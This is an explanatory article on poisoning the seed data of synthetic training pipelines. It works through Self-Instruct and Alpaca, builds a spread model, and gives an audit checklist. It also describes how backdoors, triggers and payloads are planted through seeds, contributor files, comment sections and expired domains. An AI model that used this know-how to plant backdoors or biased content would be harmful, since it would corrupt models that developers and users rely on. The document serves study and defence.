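# Poisoned Seed Data in Synthetic Training Data Pipelines

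## How a few seeds become a large training set

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes and developers use to train a language model. The developer usually begins with a small collection of prompts, worked examples or documents, called seeds. A model called the generator expands the seeds into thousands or millions of new samples, and a model called the student trains on them. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how a model trained on it behaves. If someone poisons the seeds, a handful of edits may reach a far larger dataset, every student that trains on it, and later models that train on the students' writing. Whether the edits spread that far depends heavily on what the pipeline does with each seed.

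Developers generate data mostly because human writing is slow and expensive to commission. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) attributes the success of synthetic data in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, to narrow objectives for which human annotation is too expensive or slow. Some data also barely exists unless it is generated. *SYNTH* (2025), an open synthetic dataset, was built on the observation that reasoning models need records of thoughts, actions and tool calls, which people generally do not write down. *Mimir* (2026) presents a small model with strict rules on permissible data. Its developers found too few Danish instructions that met those rules, so they built six pipelines to convert permissible texts into instruction data. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic data generation as a once-niche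 technique that is now a core component of alignment and reasoning pipelines.

### Self-Instruct, step by step

*Self-Instruct*, published in December 2022, is the classic way to expand seeds, and several other projects adopted its central idea within months. It was designed for instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of requests and responses until it answers requests instead of merely continuing text. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) observed that people who write such pairs tend to fall back on popular language-processing tasks, so they wrote a small, varied set by hand and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model without instruction tuning, generate the rest.

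1. **Fill the pool.** The authors and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks. Of these, 25 are classification tasks, which allow only a limited set of answers, and 150 are of other kinds. Each task has one instruction and one instance, meaning an output and, where the task needs it, an input.
2. **Write new instructions.** For every prompt the program samples eight instructions from the pool as demonstrations: six human-written and two that GPT-3 generated in earlier steps. The prompt is a numbered list of the eight, with number nine left blank for GPT-3 to continue. The list breaks off at number sixteen at the latest, so one call yields at most seven new instructions.
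3. **Sort them.** A second prompt has GPT-3 label each new instruction as classification or not, with 12 classification and 19 other seed instructions as demonstrations.
4. **Write the responses.** For an ordinary task GPT-3 writes any input first and then the output. For a classification task it writes the label first and then an input to match, because the usual order gave lopsided data. (For a task on detecting grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences.) The demonstrations at this step include outputs, and the authors used a fixed set of seed tasks for them.
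5. **Filter.** A new instruction survives only if its word overlap with every instruction already in the pool is below 0.7. The program also drops instructions of unsuitable length, instructions that mention things like images, duplicate instances, instances with the same input but different outputs, and outputs that repeat the input.
6. **Return to the pool.** Accepted tasks join the pool, where later prompts can use them as demonstrations.

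The overlap score in step 5 is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the balanced form of the score, two instructions of m and n words whose longest common subsequence has L words score 2L / (m + n). "Suggest a recipe for lentil soup" and "Suggest a recipe for onion soup" have six words each and share five, so they score 10/12, or 0.83, and the filter rejects whichever came second. "Give me a recipe for pea soup" has seven words and shares only four with the lentil version, so it scores 8/13, or 0.62, and passes.

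The overlap filter removes near-copies but keeps loose paraphrases. It compares only the instructions, not the responses. If two hundred responses end with the same odd sentence, the filter keeps them all, provided their instructions differ enough.

The Self-Instruct loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances for about $600 in API charges. That is roughly 300 instructions, or 470 training samples, per seed. These figures are only averages, because no instruction comes from a single seed. GPT-3 wrote each instruction from a prompt containing eight demonstrations, two of which it had generated from earlier demonstrations. Tracing a sample back to its origins requires a lineage record, a log of which seeds, prompt and generator produced each sample. For a late sample in this loop, the record must also trace each generated demonstration back to the demonstrations used to produce it.

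Wang and colleagues also checked quality. One author judged 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance each, and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had a correct and acceptable output and 54% were valid in every field. With a sample of that size, the last figure could be off by about seven points either way. Close to half of the samples had something wrong with them without any attack. For anyone auditing such a dataset, a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of tampering, though one that recurs in the same form is better evidence.

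Fine-tuning on the flawed data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, against 40.8 for an OpenAI model trained on private user data and human annotations. Gains in the human ratings nearly levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. When a stronger model rewrote all the outputs but kept the instructions and inputs, the student trained on that version did 10% better. A rewrite like this would probably discard unwanted text that appeared only in the old outputs, but unwanted text in the instructions would still reach the student.

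In the main Self-Instruct experiment, GPT-3 was both the generator and the starting point for the student. *Agentic Large Language Models* gets this wrong when it describes Self-Instruct as a way to train smaller open models on data from a stronger proprietary one. The distinction matters for counting generations, where a generation is one round of training a model and using it to write data for the next model. Self-Instruct repeats its loop many times, but the generator does not change, so all 52,445 instructions belong to one generation.

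### Other ways to use a seed

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger proprietary generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to write 52,000 samples from Self-Instruct's 175 seeds for under $500, then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. The generation script, which the group released with the model on its tatsu-lab code account, differs from Self-Instruct in two ways that matter for poisoning. First, by default each prompt shows three complete seeds, with instruction, input and output, so the generator's prompt includes any text in those seeds' outputs when it writes new tasks. Second, the script keeps generated tasks for the overlap check but draws demonstrations only from the human-written seeds, so one contaminated sample cannot serve as a demonstration for the next.

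Other methods from 2023 and 2024 use seeds differently. WizardLM rewrites an existing instruction into a harder one, so each new instruction clearly derives from one earlier instruction. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), CodecLM first reduces a seed instruction to metadata such as task type, domain and difficulty, then writes new tasks from that metadata. An attacker's exact wording would be unlikely to survive this reduction, but their choice of topic might.

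A developer can also start from documents. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on a small seed set and had it write an instruction that each of many web documents would answer. The same model then selected the best pairs for training, and they ran the cycle twice. The web documents are more exposed than the seed set because their human-written text becomes the responses that the student learns to produce. Text planted in a document can therefore reach the student without the generator reproducing it. *FineInstructions* (2026) extends this idea to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Its pipeline turns queries into reusable instruction templates and matches the templates to pretraining documents.

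For pretraining, the more direct approach is to rephrase web pages. The survey classifies WRAP (2024) as one of these transformation methods. One prompt in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* is for rewriting any document as a full Wikipedia-style article, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares rewrites as tutorials, tables, question lists and mathematics. Each page is a seed and typically yields one rewrite, so the dataset's size comes from the number of seeds. The survey distinguishes seed expansion from direct prompting, in which the developer supplies only a topic and a format. It classifies Cosmopedia (2024), which contains 25 billion tokens of textbooks, stories and blog posts, as a prompted dataset.

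GPT-3, text-davinci-003 and the first LLaMA are now outdated, but developers still use the same basic recipe. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) prompts GPT-4o for new school-mathematics questions by showing it five examples from the seed dataset and one question selected with the help of the student model. Seed collections have changed more in size and, in some projects, in how carefully developers document them.

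*SYNTH*, released in November 2025, is the best-documented of the recent cases. Its builders started from 50,000 Wikipedia articles that volunteer editors had marked as vital, and added about 3,000 formalised exercises, which they multiplied by randomly varying the starting values. They attributed every input text and re-released those texts with the dataset, so outsiders can inspect the seeds. Tracing a sample back to its seeds is still not simple, because a sample for retrieval tasks may draw on up to ten sources, and the builders made multi-turn conversations from single exchanges that the pipelines had already generated.

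*Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a Romanian model family whose developers extracted topics from Romanian web pages, filtered them, and passed each accepted topic once to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to write a short explanatory passage. The pipeline then expanded the material a second time and turned it into several types of instruction. Because each seed topic produced exactly one expanded passage, a contaminated topic would mainly affect the examples derived from it. The developers state that they wanted subject matter from the Romanian web, not verified facts, so the pipeline was not designed to catch false claims.

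*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses 88,334 seed questions: 53,125 in mathematics, 26,041 in science and 9,168 in code. The model being trained writes several candidate answers to each question, and a verifier decides which to keep. The seeds are therefore also the query set, the collection of prompts for which a generator writes responses. In Self-Instruct, the query set differs from the seeds because GPT-3 wrote most of the requests it answered.

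An attacker who altered five of the 175 Self-Instruct seeds would control almost 3% of them, while altering five of the 88,334 questions would give control of less than 0.006%. A count of bad seeds is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the collection. Who could make such edits and how often a generator would copy them are separate questions.

### Poison, payload, trigger and backdoor

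Suppose a developer builds a recipe assistant from 200 seeds, each a cooking question with an example answer. Someone wants the finished assistant to list Tindle mustard, an invented brand, among the ingredients whenever a user mentions a picnic, so they add it to the answers in four seeds about picnic food.

The four edited seeds are the poison, data altered on purpose to change how a model trained on it behaves. The payload is the content or behaviour the attacker wants to appear, here the mustard in the ingredient list. The trigger is the input feature that sets the behaviour off, here the mention of a picnic. If the student learns to add the mustard only when a request mentions a picnic, it has a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present, so a tester who never mentions a picnic will not find it.

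Poison does not need a trigger. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied poison with and without triggers in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, and one of their examples without a trigger is a false value for the mathematical constant e. A bad seed is poison only if someone planted it deliberately. If the developer's own cook wrote seeds that favored mustard out of personal taste, the effect on the student model could be the same as an attack's.

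### Four measures that can disagree

Four numbers describe how far poison has travelled.

- The **poisoning rate** is the share of seeds or training samples that the attacker altered. Four seeds out of 200 is 2%.
- The **infection rate** is the share of generated samples that contain the payload.
- The **amplification factor** is the infection rate of a stage's output divided by the poisoned share of its input. Above 1, the stage has concentrated the poison. Below 1, it has diluted it.
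- The **attack success rate** is the share of test prompts on which a trained model shows the attacker's behaviour. For a backdoor, the test prompts contain the trigger.

The last two rates in particular look alike and count different things. The infection rate covers all samples, whatever they are about, while the attack success rate of a backdoor covers only prompts with the trigger. Let t be the share of generated samples that contain the trigger, c the share of those that carry the payload, and u the share of all other samples that carry it. Then

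infection rate = t × c + (1 − t) × u.

A clean backdoor has u close to zero, so its infection rate cannot exceed t. If one sample in a thousand mentions a picnic, the infection rate is at most 0.1%, even when every picnic recipe contains the mustard. The student may still learn the association very well, because it trains on no picnic recipes without the mustard.

The table shows the measures for four versions of the recipe assistant, each with 50,000 generated samples. All the figures are invented.

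| What happens to the payload | Poisoned seeds | Poisoning rate | Infected samples | Infection rate | Amplification factor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears only in picnic recipes | 4 of 200 | 2% | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 90% |
| Appears in closing remarks on all subjects | 4 of 200 | 2% | 30,000 | 60% | 30 | 20% |
| Sits in seed answers that the generator never sees | 40 of 200 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
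| Appears only in picnic recipes, much larger seed set | 2 of 20,000 | 0.01% | 50 | 0.1% | 10 | 90% |

In the second row, the brand name appears in most of the dataset, but the attack mostly fails because the student has learned to mention the mustard in a closing remark and the test counts only ingredient lists. In the third row, the attacker altered a fifth of the seeds with no effect, because this version of the pipeline shows the generator only the seeds' questions, not their answers.

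The first and last rows differ only in the seed set. Their students train on the same 50 infected samples and behave the same, although one amplification factor is 200 times the other. The factor measures how the pipeline changed the poisoned share of the data, so a developer cannot judge the risk to the student from it alone. Because the infection rate cannot exceed 100%, the factor cannot exceed 1 divided by the poisoned share of the input. This limit is 50 at a poisoning rate of 2% and 5 at a rate of 20%, so factors from experiments with different poisoning rates are hard to compare.

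Attack success and infection rates also differ widely in real measurements. Liang and colleagues poisoned 2% of the samples used to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model, then had the model answer ordinary queries. They poisoned the generator's training data rather than its seeds, but the same measures apply. One standard backdoor, which made the model refuse requests containing the trigger, had an attack success rate of 100% and an infection rate of 0.02%. Dividing the infection rate by the 2% poisoning rate gives an amplification factor of 0.01.

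They also modified a different backdoor, one for negative replies, so that its payload would appear in unrelated samples. The infection rate for this backdoor was 61.42%, a factor of about 31, but the attack success rate was only 18.5%. Both success rates were measured on the poisoned generator, so a student trained on its samples would have to be tested separately.

The success rate in the second case is probably low because of how the modified attack stores its payload. Liang and colleagues insert the payload into unrelated responses as plain text. If the original payload was a dialogue, they turn it into a statement about how to answer a certain question. A model can learn to repeat such a statement in the middle of other answers without learning to act on it.

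## Finding out who can plant poison, and where

Someone could plant poison in at least three parts of a synthetic data pipeline: the seeds, the data used to train the generator, and the instructions sent to the generator with each seed. Different people can usually reach each of these, so an auditor should work out who can edit what before estimating the damage.

### Three attackers

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure and supplies the finished model. This distinction works well for one model and its training set, but a synthetic pipeline has two models and a prompt, so dividing attackers by what they can alter is more useful.

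| What the attacker alters | What they control | What they must know | What they cannot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | The text of some examples, questions or documents | Which parts of a seed the generator sees, and what reviewers will accept | How often the program uses each seed, what the generator writes from it, which samples the filters keep |
| The generator's training data | Some of the generator's habits, in every pipeline that uses it | That developers will generate data with this model, and roughly what they will ask it | The seeds, the prompts, the filters, any later training of the generator |
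| The generator's instructions | What every prompt asks for, whichever seed it contains | What output format the filters accept | Whether the generator complies, which samples the filters keep, how the student trains |

The last row comes from reasoning about how pipelines work, not from an experiment.

Liang and colleagues altered the generator's training data but not its queries. An auditor who reads only the seeds and prompts of such a pipeline will find nothing wrong. The same is true if the developer downloads a generator that someone poisoned during training.

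An attacker who controls the instructions has the strongest position, because one added line reaches every sample, while a poisoned seed reaches only the samples whose prompts include it. Tampering with the instructions is also the easiest to check for, since they usually fit in one short file. A developer who copies a public generation script, such as Alpaca's, should compare the copy with the original.

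### The audit, step by step

Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote a 2025 study of poisoning during pretraining, suggested to Fortune (2025) that companies treat data pipelines the way manufacturers treat supply chains, and verify their sources more carefully. For seeds, that could mean the following steps.

1. List every source of seeds, then list the sources of those sources. Alpaca took its 175 seeds from Self-Instruct, so an edit to the original list could have reached both projects. Include anything else the program copies into a prompt, such as topic labels and file names.
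2. For each source, write down who can change it. The answer may be two employees, anyone with an account, or whoever owns a web address today. Check the actual permissions, because the official policy may be out of date.
3. Write down who reviews changes and what they see. A reviewer who sees only the answers cannot approve the questions. The review should also cover deletions, since removing seeds changes what the generator imitates. Fendley and colleagues call poisoning by deletion an understudied area.
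4. Save the reviewed version with a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, and have the generator read that copy. Otherwise someone can edit a seed after its review.
5. Count the samples that descend from each seed, using the lineage record if there is one. Start the detailed inspection with seeds that many people can edit and that have many descendants.

The count in step 5 depends on how many seeds each prompt showed. Alpaca has 52,000 samples and 175 seeds, and each prompt showed three seeds. If the program drew them evenly and the filter treated them alike, each seed appeared in the prompts behind 52,000 × 3 / 175 samples, or about 890. Dividing samples by seeds alone gives about 300, which is too low. Not all of the 890 samples would copy anything from the seed, so this is the number to inspect, not an estimate of how many are poisoned.

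The sampling rule can also give the least trustworthy seeds the most descendants. Suppose the recipe assistant has 150 seeds from the developer's cooks, 40 from user requests and 10 from crawled web pages, and the generator writes 60,000 samples, each from one seed. With even sampling, each seed has 300 descendants. If the developer instead takes a third of the samples from each source for variety, each cook's seed has 133 descendants and each crawled page has 2,000. A stranger who can edit one of those pages can then affect 15 times as many samples as a cook who writes one seed.

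### Contributors and crowdworkers

Some projects have openly invited outsiders to write seeds, including InstructLab, which IBM describes as an open-source initiative by Red Hat and IBM. Contributors submitted skills, such as writing a promotional email, with at least five seed examples each, and the project used the examples to generate training data. InstructLab's GitHub page now marks this collection, called the taxonomy, as a public archive, so this route is closed. Companies still use the file format internally, and Red Hat's *Creating skills and knowledge YAML files* explains how customers can write their own seed files, again with at least five examples.

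The method can turn a seed collection into a very large dataset. *LAB* (2024), which introduced it, used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to generate 1.2 million samples from a taxonomy.

InstructLab probably had a better review process than many private pipelines. Its review guide describes a manual check of each submission, then a trial run of the generator, before inclusion in the next model update. The trial run is useful because it shows reviewers what the generator produces from a seed, but it would probably miss a payload that appears in one sample out of several thousand. The files also helped with tracing, since each had a field for the contributor's GitHub username and a list of sources. The contributor fills in both, so an auditor should also check the repository's own record of who submitted the file.

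A person who contributes a new skill may write every example for it, so five poisoned seeds could be a negligible share of the whole taxonomy and still be 100% of the seeds for that skill. The generator also receives text besides the question-and-answer pairs. According to the InstructLab taxonomy guide, the folder structure forms part of the generator's prompt, and in Red Hat's version the generator receives a field that names the subject. A contributor who chooses those names therefore has a little of the power of someone who controls the instructions.

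An attacker can also poison crowdsourced datasets, to which many people contribute tasks. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) attacked four classification datasets by rewriting the instructions attached to a small share of the training examples, as little as 1% in some cases. They left the examples and labels unchanged. In the strongest version, ChatGPT wrote plausible task instructions, and the presence of such an instruction became the trigger. Google's FLAN-T5, trained on this data, gave the attacker's chosen label in 95% of the triggered tests on average, compared with 46% for the best attack that altered the examples instead. The model's accuracy on clean tests hardly changed.

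A reviewer who checked only whether the labels were right would have approved every poisoned item. These are older models, though, and Xu and colleagues trained them directly on the poisoned data. Their results don't show whether a generator would copy such an instruction into new samples.

### Public datasets and logged prompts

Fendley and colleagues count more than 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data. The person who uploaded a dataset can normally change it later, so a developer who always downloads the latest version lets that person keep changing the seeds. The developer can prevent this by saving one reviewed version and using that instead.

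A saved copy of a list of web addresses offers less protection, because the content is still stored elsewhere. In 2024, Carlini and others showed that an attacker could buy expired domains still listed in published datasets and put new content at the old addresses (recounted in Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). Carlini and others also showed that edits to Wikipedia could be used for poisoning. For both routes, the auditor needs the date the developer fetched the text as well as the address.

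When seeds come from logged user prompts, anyone who can use the product can write one. The developer may know only that person's account number, and there may be no review. One person can also send the same request thousands of times, so the record should show how many accounts each set of similar prompts came from. A user controls only the request, and the generator writes a new response, so an attacker must get the generator to produce the payload, for example by asking for it. The attacker has more control if the pipeline also reuses the logged answers or selects conversations by user ratings. All of this is inferred from how such logs work, not measured.

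### Crawled pages

A developer who rewrites web pages into training data uses those pages as seeds, and many sites let visitors add text. Graf and colleagues studied how much of that text could reach a pretraining corpus. They multiplied three probabilities: that an attacker can add text to a page, that the text is still there after a crawler saves the page and a program extracts its plain text, and that the page then passes the filters.

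They searched for comment sections in 181,857 pages from a recent release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. The shares below are theirs, and the page counts are those shares of 100,000 crawled pages.

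| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

That is 0.13% of all crawled pages (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). The filters removed about 95% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2% against 5.5%. The filters score whole pages rather than detect poison, so an auditor cannot infer from a high rejection rate that they would catch an attack.

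Earlier work found that 250 poisoned pages were enough to backdoor a pretrained model. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 comments to stay up.

The real numbers could be quite different. To avoid harming live sites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data, with anonymous comments allowed. For the 3.4% figure, they counted every page with a detected comment section as open to attack, even if it had spam protection or a moderator. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the 0.13%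 would fall to about 0.03%. They also tested only one set of filters.

Advertisements did not work as a route for planting poison. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in saved pages, because advertising networks load their content only after the page opens in a browser. When they opened 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements were in separate frames that text extraction cannot read. The little advertising text on the pages themselves came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

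Their rewriting test is the most relevant to a synthetic pipeline. They took poisoned pages that had passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Plain claims that one brand or company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages (an amplification factor of 0.65), while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. Unsafe answers survived in 70% of cases, but the trigger that was supposed to set them off survived in only 6.7%, so rewriting broke most of the backdoors. If plain claims survive at the same rate in the 0.13% of crawled pages, about 0.09% of crawled pages would carry a claim into the rewritten data.

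Graf and colleagues also trained small models from scratch with poison that favoured one brand. In the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, poison making up 0.1% of the training text raised the preference for the brand from 52.5% to 71.5% of test comparisons. After instruction tuning on clean data, this 19-point increase shrank to 2.6 points. A short comment is a small part of most pages, so comments planted in 0.13% of pages would make up much less than 0.1% of the text. Even when poison was 0.001% of the text, the model's preference shifted by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after.

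### People who are already trying

Some people want to poison AI training data. In January 2026, Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that aims to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect poisoned data. The claim that its members work for major American AI companies rests on an anonymous source. A plugin for the forum software Discourse, called *Discourse Poison Fountain*, adds hidden links to poisoned pages for visitors who are not logged in. By default, it also lists those pages in robots.txt, the file that asks crawlers to stay away from parts of a site, so crawlers that respect the file should avoid them. According to the plugin's description, the content will harm a model trained on it. This is good evidence of the developer's intent, but it doesn't show that the poisoning works.

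Others have commercial reasons. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum say sellers of peptides and hormone therapy have spammed it so that AI chatbots will pick up their posts. If the sellers mean to influence what a model learns, this is also poisoning.

The apparent successes so far look like the result of web searches rather than poisoned training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose posts got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. According to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page, the answer cited a false news article, so the system had probably found the story through a web search when someone asked. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*,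 relays a similar case, in which chatbots repeated a fake article about hot-dog-eating journalists less than 24 hours after it went online. Despite the title of Schneier's piece, that is too soon for training to be a likely explanation.

These cases still matter when the generator searches the web while it writes samples, because a page planted yesterday could then affect today's training data. Every page the generator retrieves therefore belongs on the list of seeds.

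None of these campaigns or incidents is a documented case of someone poisoning the seeds of a working pipeline. Xu and colleagues and Graf and colleagues poisoned data in their own experiments. InstructLab's documents show that outsiders could submit seeds, but not that anyone submitted a bad one. Real cases may have gone unnoticed or unpublished. Without a lineage record, a developer who finds odd behavior in a student model is unlikely to trace it to an edited seed.

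## Estimating how far one poisoned seed spreads during generation

One poisoned seed among Self-Instruct's 175 could affect anywhere from a few dozen to more than a thousand of the 52,445 generated tasks. The range is wide because the result depends on how often the generator imitates a single demonstration, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of that. The arithmetic still shows which steps matter and how much imitation it would take for the poison's share of the data to grow.

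### From one seed to a new task

Suppose one of the 175 seeds is a question about what to pack for a picnic, and an attacker has added Tindle mustard to its example answer. Self-Instruct draws six human-written seeds for each prompt, so this one appears in 3.4% of the prompts (6/175). If all prompts yield about the same number of accepted tasks, the seed was in the prompt for about 1,800 of the 52,445 instructions.

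The generator then has to imitate the seed. Showing a model several examples works well partly because the model can mimic their patterns, according to *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025). From the picnic seed, the generator could copy the topic (another question about outdoor food), the wording (a phrase from the question) or the format (a request for a packing list), and it can copy any one of these without the others.

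Wang and colleagues compared each generated instruction with its most similar seed and found that a good number had little overlap with any seed, so wholesale copying was probably not the norm. But neither this comparison nor the duplicate filter can rule out the copying of short phrases. The generated instructions averaged 16 words, and the filter would drop one of two instructions of that length only if they shared at least twelve words in the same order.

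A phrase may also recur for reasons unrelated to the seeds. *MetaSynth* (Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2025) notes that when developers generate financial texts from similar prompts, many of the texts open with nearly the same remark about how fast finance is changing. An auditor who finds a recurring phrase should check whether it also appears in samples whose prompts did not include the suspect seed.

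Copies probably appear in clusters. One call to GPT-3 produces a list of up to seven new instructions, so if the second one repeats a phrase from the seed, the context contains that phrase twice while GPT-3 writes the rest.

### When only half of the backdoor survives

The picnic backdoor needs both the trigger and the payload in the same sample, and Self-Instruct can easily separate them. The prompt for new instructions includes only the seeds' instructions, so the mustard doesn't appear in it. The generator may write several new picnic questions from this prompt, but it answers them later from a different one, which contains a fixed set of seeds with their outputs. If the picnic seed is not in that set, a clean generator will answer normally, without mentioning the invented brand.

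For the attacker, this may be worse than no copying at all. The student now trains on picnic questions with ordinary answers, which teach it that picnics and mustard don't go together. Suppose that 20% of the 1,800 tasks keep the picnic and 5% of those also mention the mustard. The dataset then has 18 samples that teach the backdoor and 342 that teach the opposite. (These percentages are invented.)

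If the picnic seed is in the fixed set, it appears in the prompt for the responses to all 40,861 generated instructions that are not classification tasks. Even if only one in 200 of those responses contained the brand name, about 200 instructions would be infected. Most would have nothing to do with picnics, so the student would learn to advertise the mustard brand on other topics too. An auditor of a pipeline with fixed demonstrations should read those few seeds first.

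In Alpaca, the trigger and payload are more likely to stay together because each prompt shows complete seeds and the generator writes the new instruction and its output in the same call.

Rewriting can also break a backdoor by removing its trigger. In the web-page experiment by Graf and colleagues, paraphrasing usually removed the trigger, though the payload usually survived.

In Self-Instruct, a poisoned seed gives the attacker some influence over the queries, an advantage that a poisoned generator lacks. Standard poisoning of the generator barely reached its samples, and Liang and colleagues argue that even a poisoning rate of 40% would not help, because the attacker does not control the queries. An attacker who plants a picnic question as a seed can make picnic questions more common, which should give the payload more chances to appear. This is an inference from how the loop works rather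 than a measured effect.

### A simplified model of the loop

Call a generated task marked if it carries the feature of the seed that the auditor is tracking, such as its topic, a phrase or the payload. The model needs three quantities:

- s is the poisoned share of the human-written seeds.
- g is the marked share of the generated tasks in the pool.
- c is the chance that one poisoned or marked demonstration in the prompt marks a new task. (This is a different c from the one in the earlier formula for the infection rate.)

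Each prompt contains six human-written demonstrations and two generated ones, so it contains 6s + 2g poisoned or marked demonstrations on average. While both shares are small, two of them rarely land in the same prompt, and the chance that a new task is marked is about c(6s + 2g). In the long run, the marked share of new tasks settles at the marked share of the tasks already in the pool:

g = c(6s + 2g), and therefore g/s = 6c / (1 − 2c).

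If the mark is the payload, g/s is the amplification factor of the generation stage.

For example, suppose c = 0.1 and one poisoned seed was in the prompt for about 1,800 tasks. The seed marks 180 of them directly. Those 180 return to the pool and serve as demonstrations, which adds 2c, or 20%, as many again. That is 36 more tasks, which in turn add about 7, and so on, for a total of 225. An even share of the dataset would be 300 tasks per seed, so the poison ends up in fewer tasks than an even share, by a factor of 0.75.

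The table compares Self-Instruct with two designs that never reuse generated tasks as demonstrations. The first still includes six human-written seeds in each prompt, and the second includes three, as Alpaca does.

| c | Factor in Self-Instruct | Marked tasks from one seed in 175 | Factor with six seeds, no reuse | Factor with three seeds, no reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 18 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
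| 0.05 | 0.33 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 225 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.125 | 1.0 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 600 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 1,350 | 1.8 | 0.90 |

The break-even point in Self-Instruct is c = 1/8 because a generator that took the feature from exactly one of its eight demonstrations, chosen at random, would copy each with probability 1/8 and leave the shares unchanged. The poisoned seed's share grows only if the generator copies it more often than the other demonstrations. With three demonstrations and no reuse, the break-even point is 1/3.

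Reuse matters little when c is low. At c = 0.05 it raises the factor only from 0.30 to 0.33, while at c = 0.3 it multiplies the factor by 2.5. A single generated task has far less influence than a seed, because the two places for generated tasks in each prompt are filled from a growing pool. By the same arithmetic, the hundredth generated task would appear in the prompts for about 13 later tasks, compared with 1,800 for the seed.

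### Where the model breaks down

As c approaches 0.5, the formula's result grows without limit, and above 0.5 it gives meaningless negative numbers. The real factor stays finite because the marked share cannot exceed 100% and the run eventually ends. At c = 0.45, the formula gives a factor of 27. Calculating the loop step by step up to 52,445 tasks, and allowing for prompts with more than one marked demonstration, gives about 15, or 8.6% of the dataset. This calculation assumes that the first ten tasks came from human-written seeds alone. Below c = 0.3, the two methods give nearly the same result.

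If the duplicate filter keeps marked tasks only half as often as others, it effectively halves c. At c = 0.2, this lowers the factor from 2.0 to 0.75, so removing half of the copies at each step removes more than half of the poison overall. The filter should also reject a larger share of picnic questions as the pool fills with them. It would do very little against a short phrase inside otherwise different instructions, for the reason given above.

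The model also assumes that a copy is as easy to imitate as the original. If the human-written seed has c = 0.2 but the generated copies have c = 0.1, the factor is 6 × 0.2 / (1 − 2 × 0.1), or 1.5 instead of 2.0. Such a drop in c seems likely for topics, which tend to drift. For example, a picnic question may lead to one about camping, which leads to one about tents. A fixed phrase may fade less, because it either survives or doesn't.

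All of these figures are averages. With only one poisoned seed, the spread depends a lot on whether the generator happens to copy it early, so two runs of the same pipeline could differ noticeably.

### Pipelines that use each seed once

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* defines seed expansion as iteratively amplifying a few examples into a large corpus. "Amplifying" here refers to the size of the dataset, and a pipeline can turn a hundred documents into a million samples without raising the poisoned share.

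If a pipeline rewrites each document once and never feeds the results back, the amplification factor is the rate at which the payload survives. This rate was 0.65 for the plain brand claims that Graf and colleagues tested. Rewriting each document ten times would produce ten times as many infected samples and ten times as many clean ones, so the factor would stay the same. It can exceed 1 only if poisoned documents yield more accepted samples per document than clean ones do, for example because the developer samples some sources more heavily.

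*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of poisoned seeds, although its pipeline trains a safety classifier rather than a chatbot. The pipeline expands 300 seed examples into 1,000 variants, using each seed three or four times. The researchers poisoned 18 of the seeds, or 6%. These yield at most 54 to 72 poisoned variants, or about 6% of the 1,000, so the factor for this stage is about 1 at most. Once the developer adds the other training data, the poison makes up no more than 1% of 6,000 samples. *Rapid Poison* claims in its impact statement that one crafted input expands into hundreds of poisoned examples, which contradicts its own figure of three or four.

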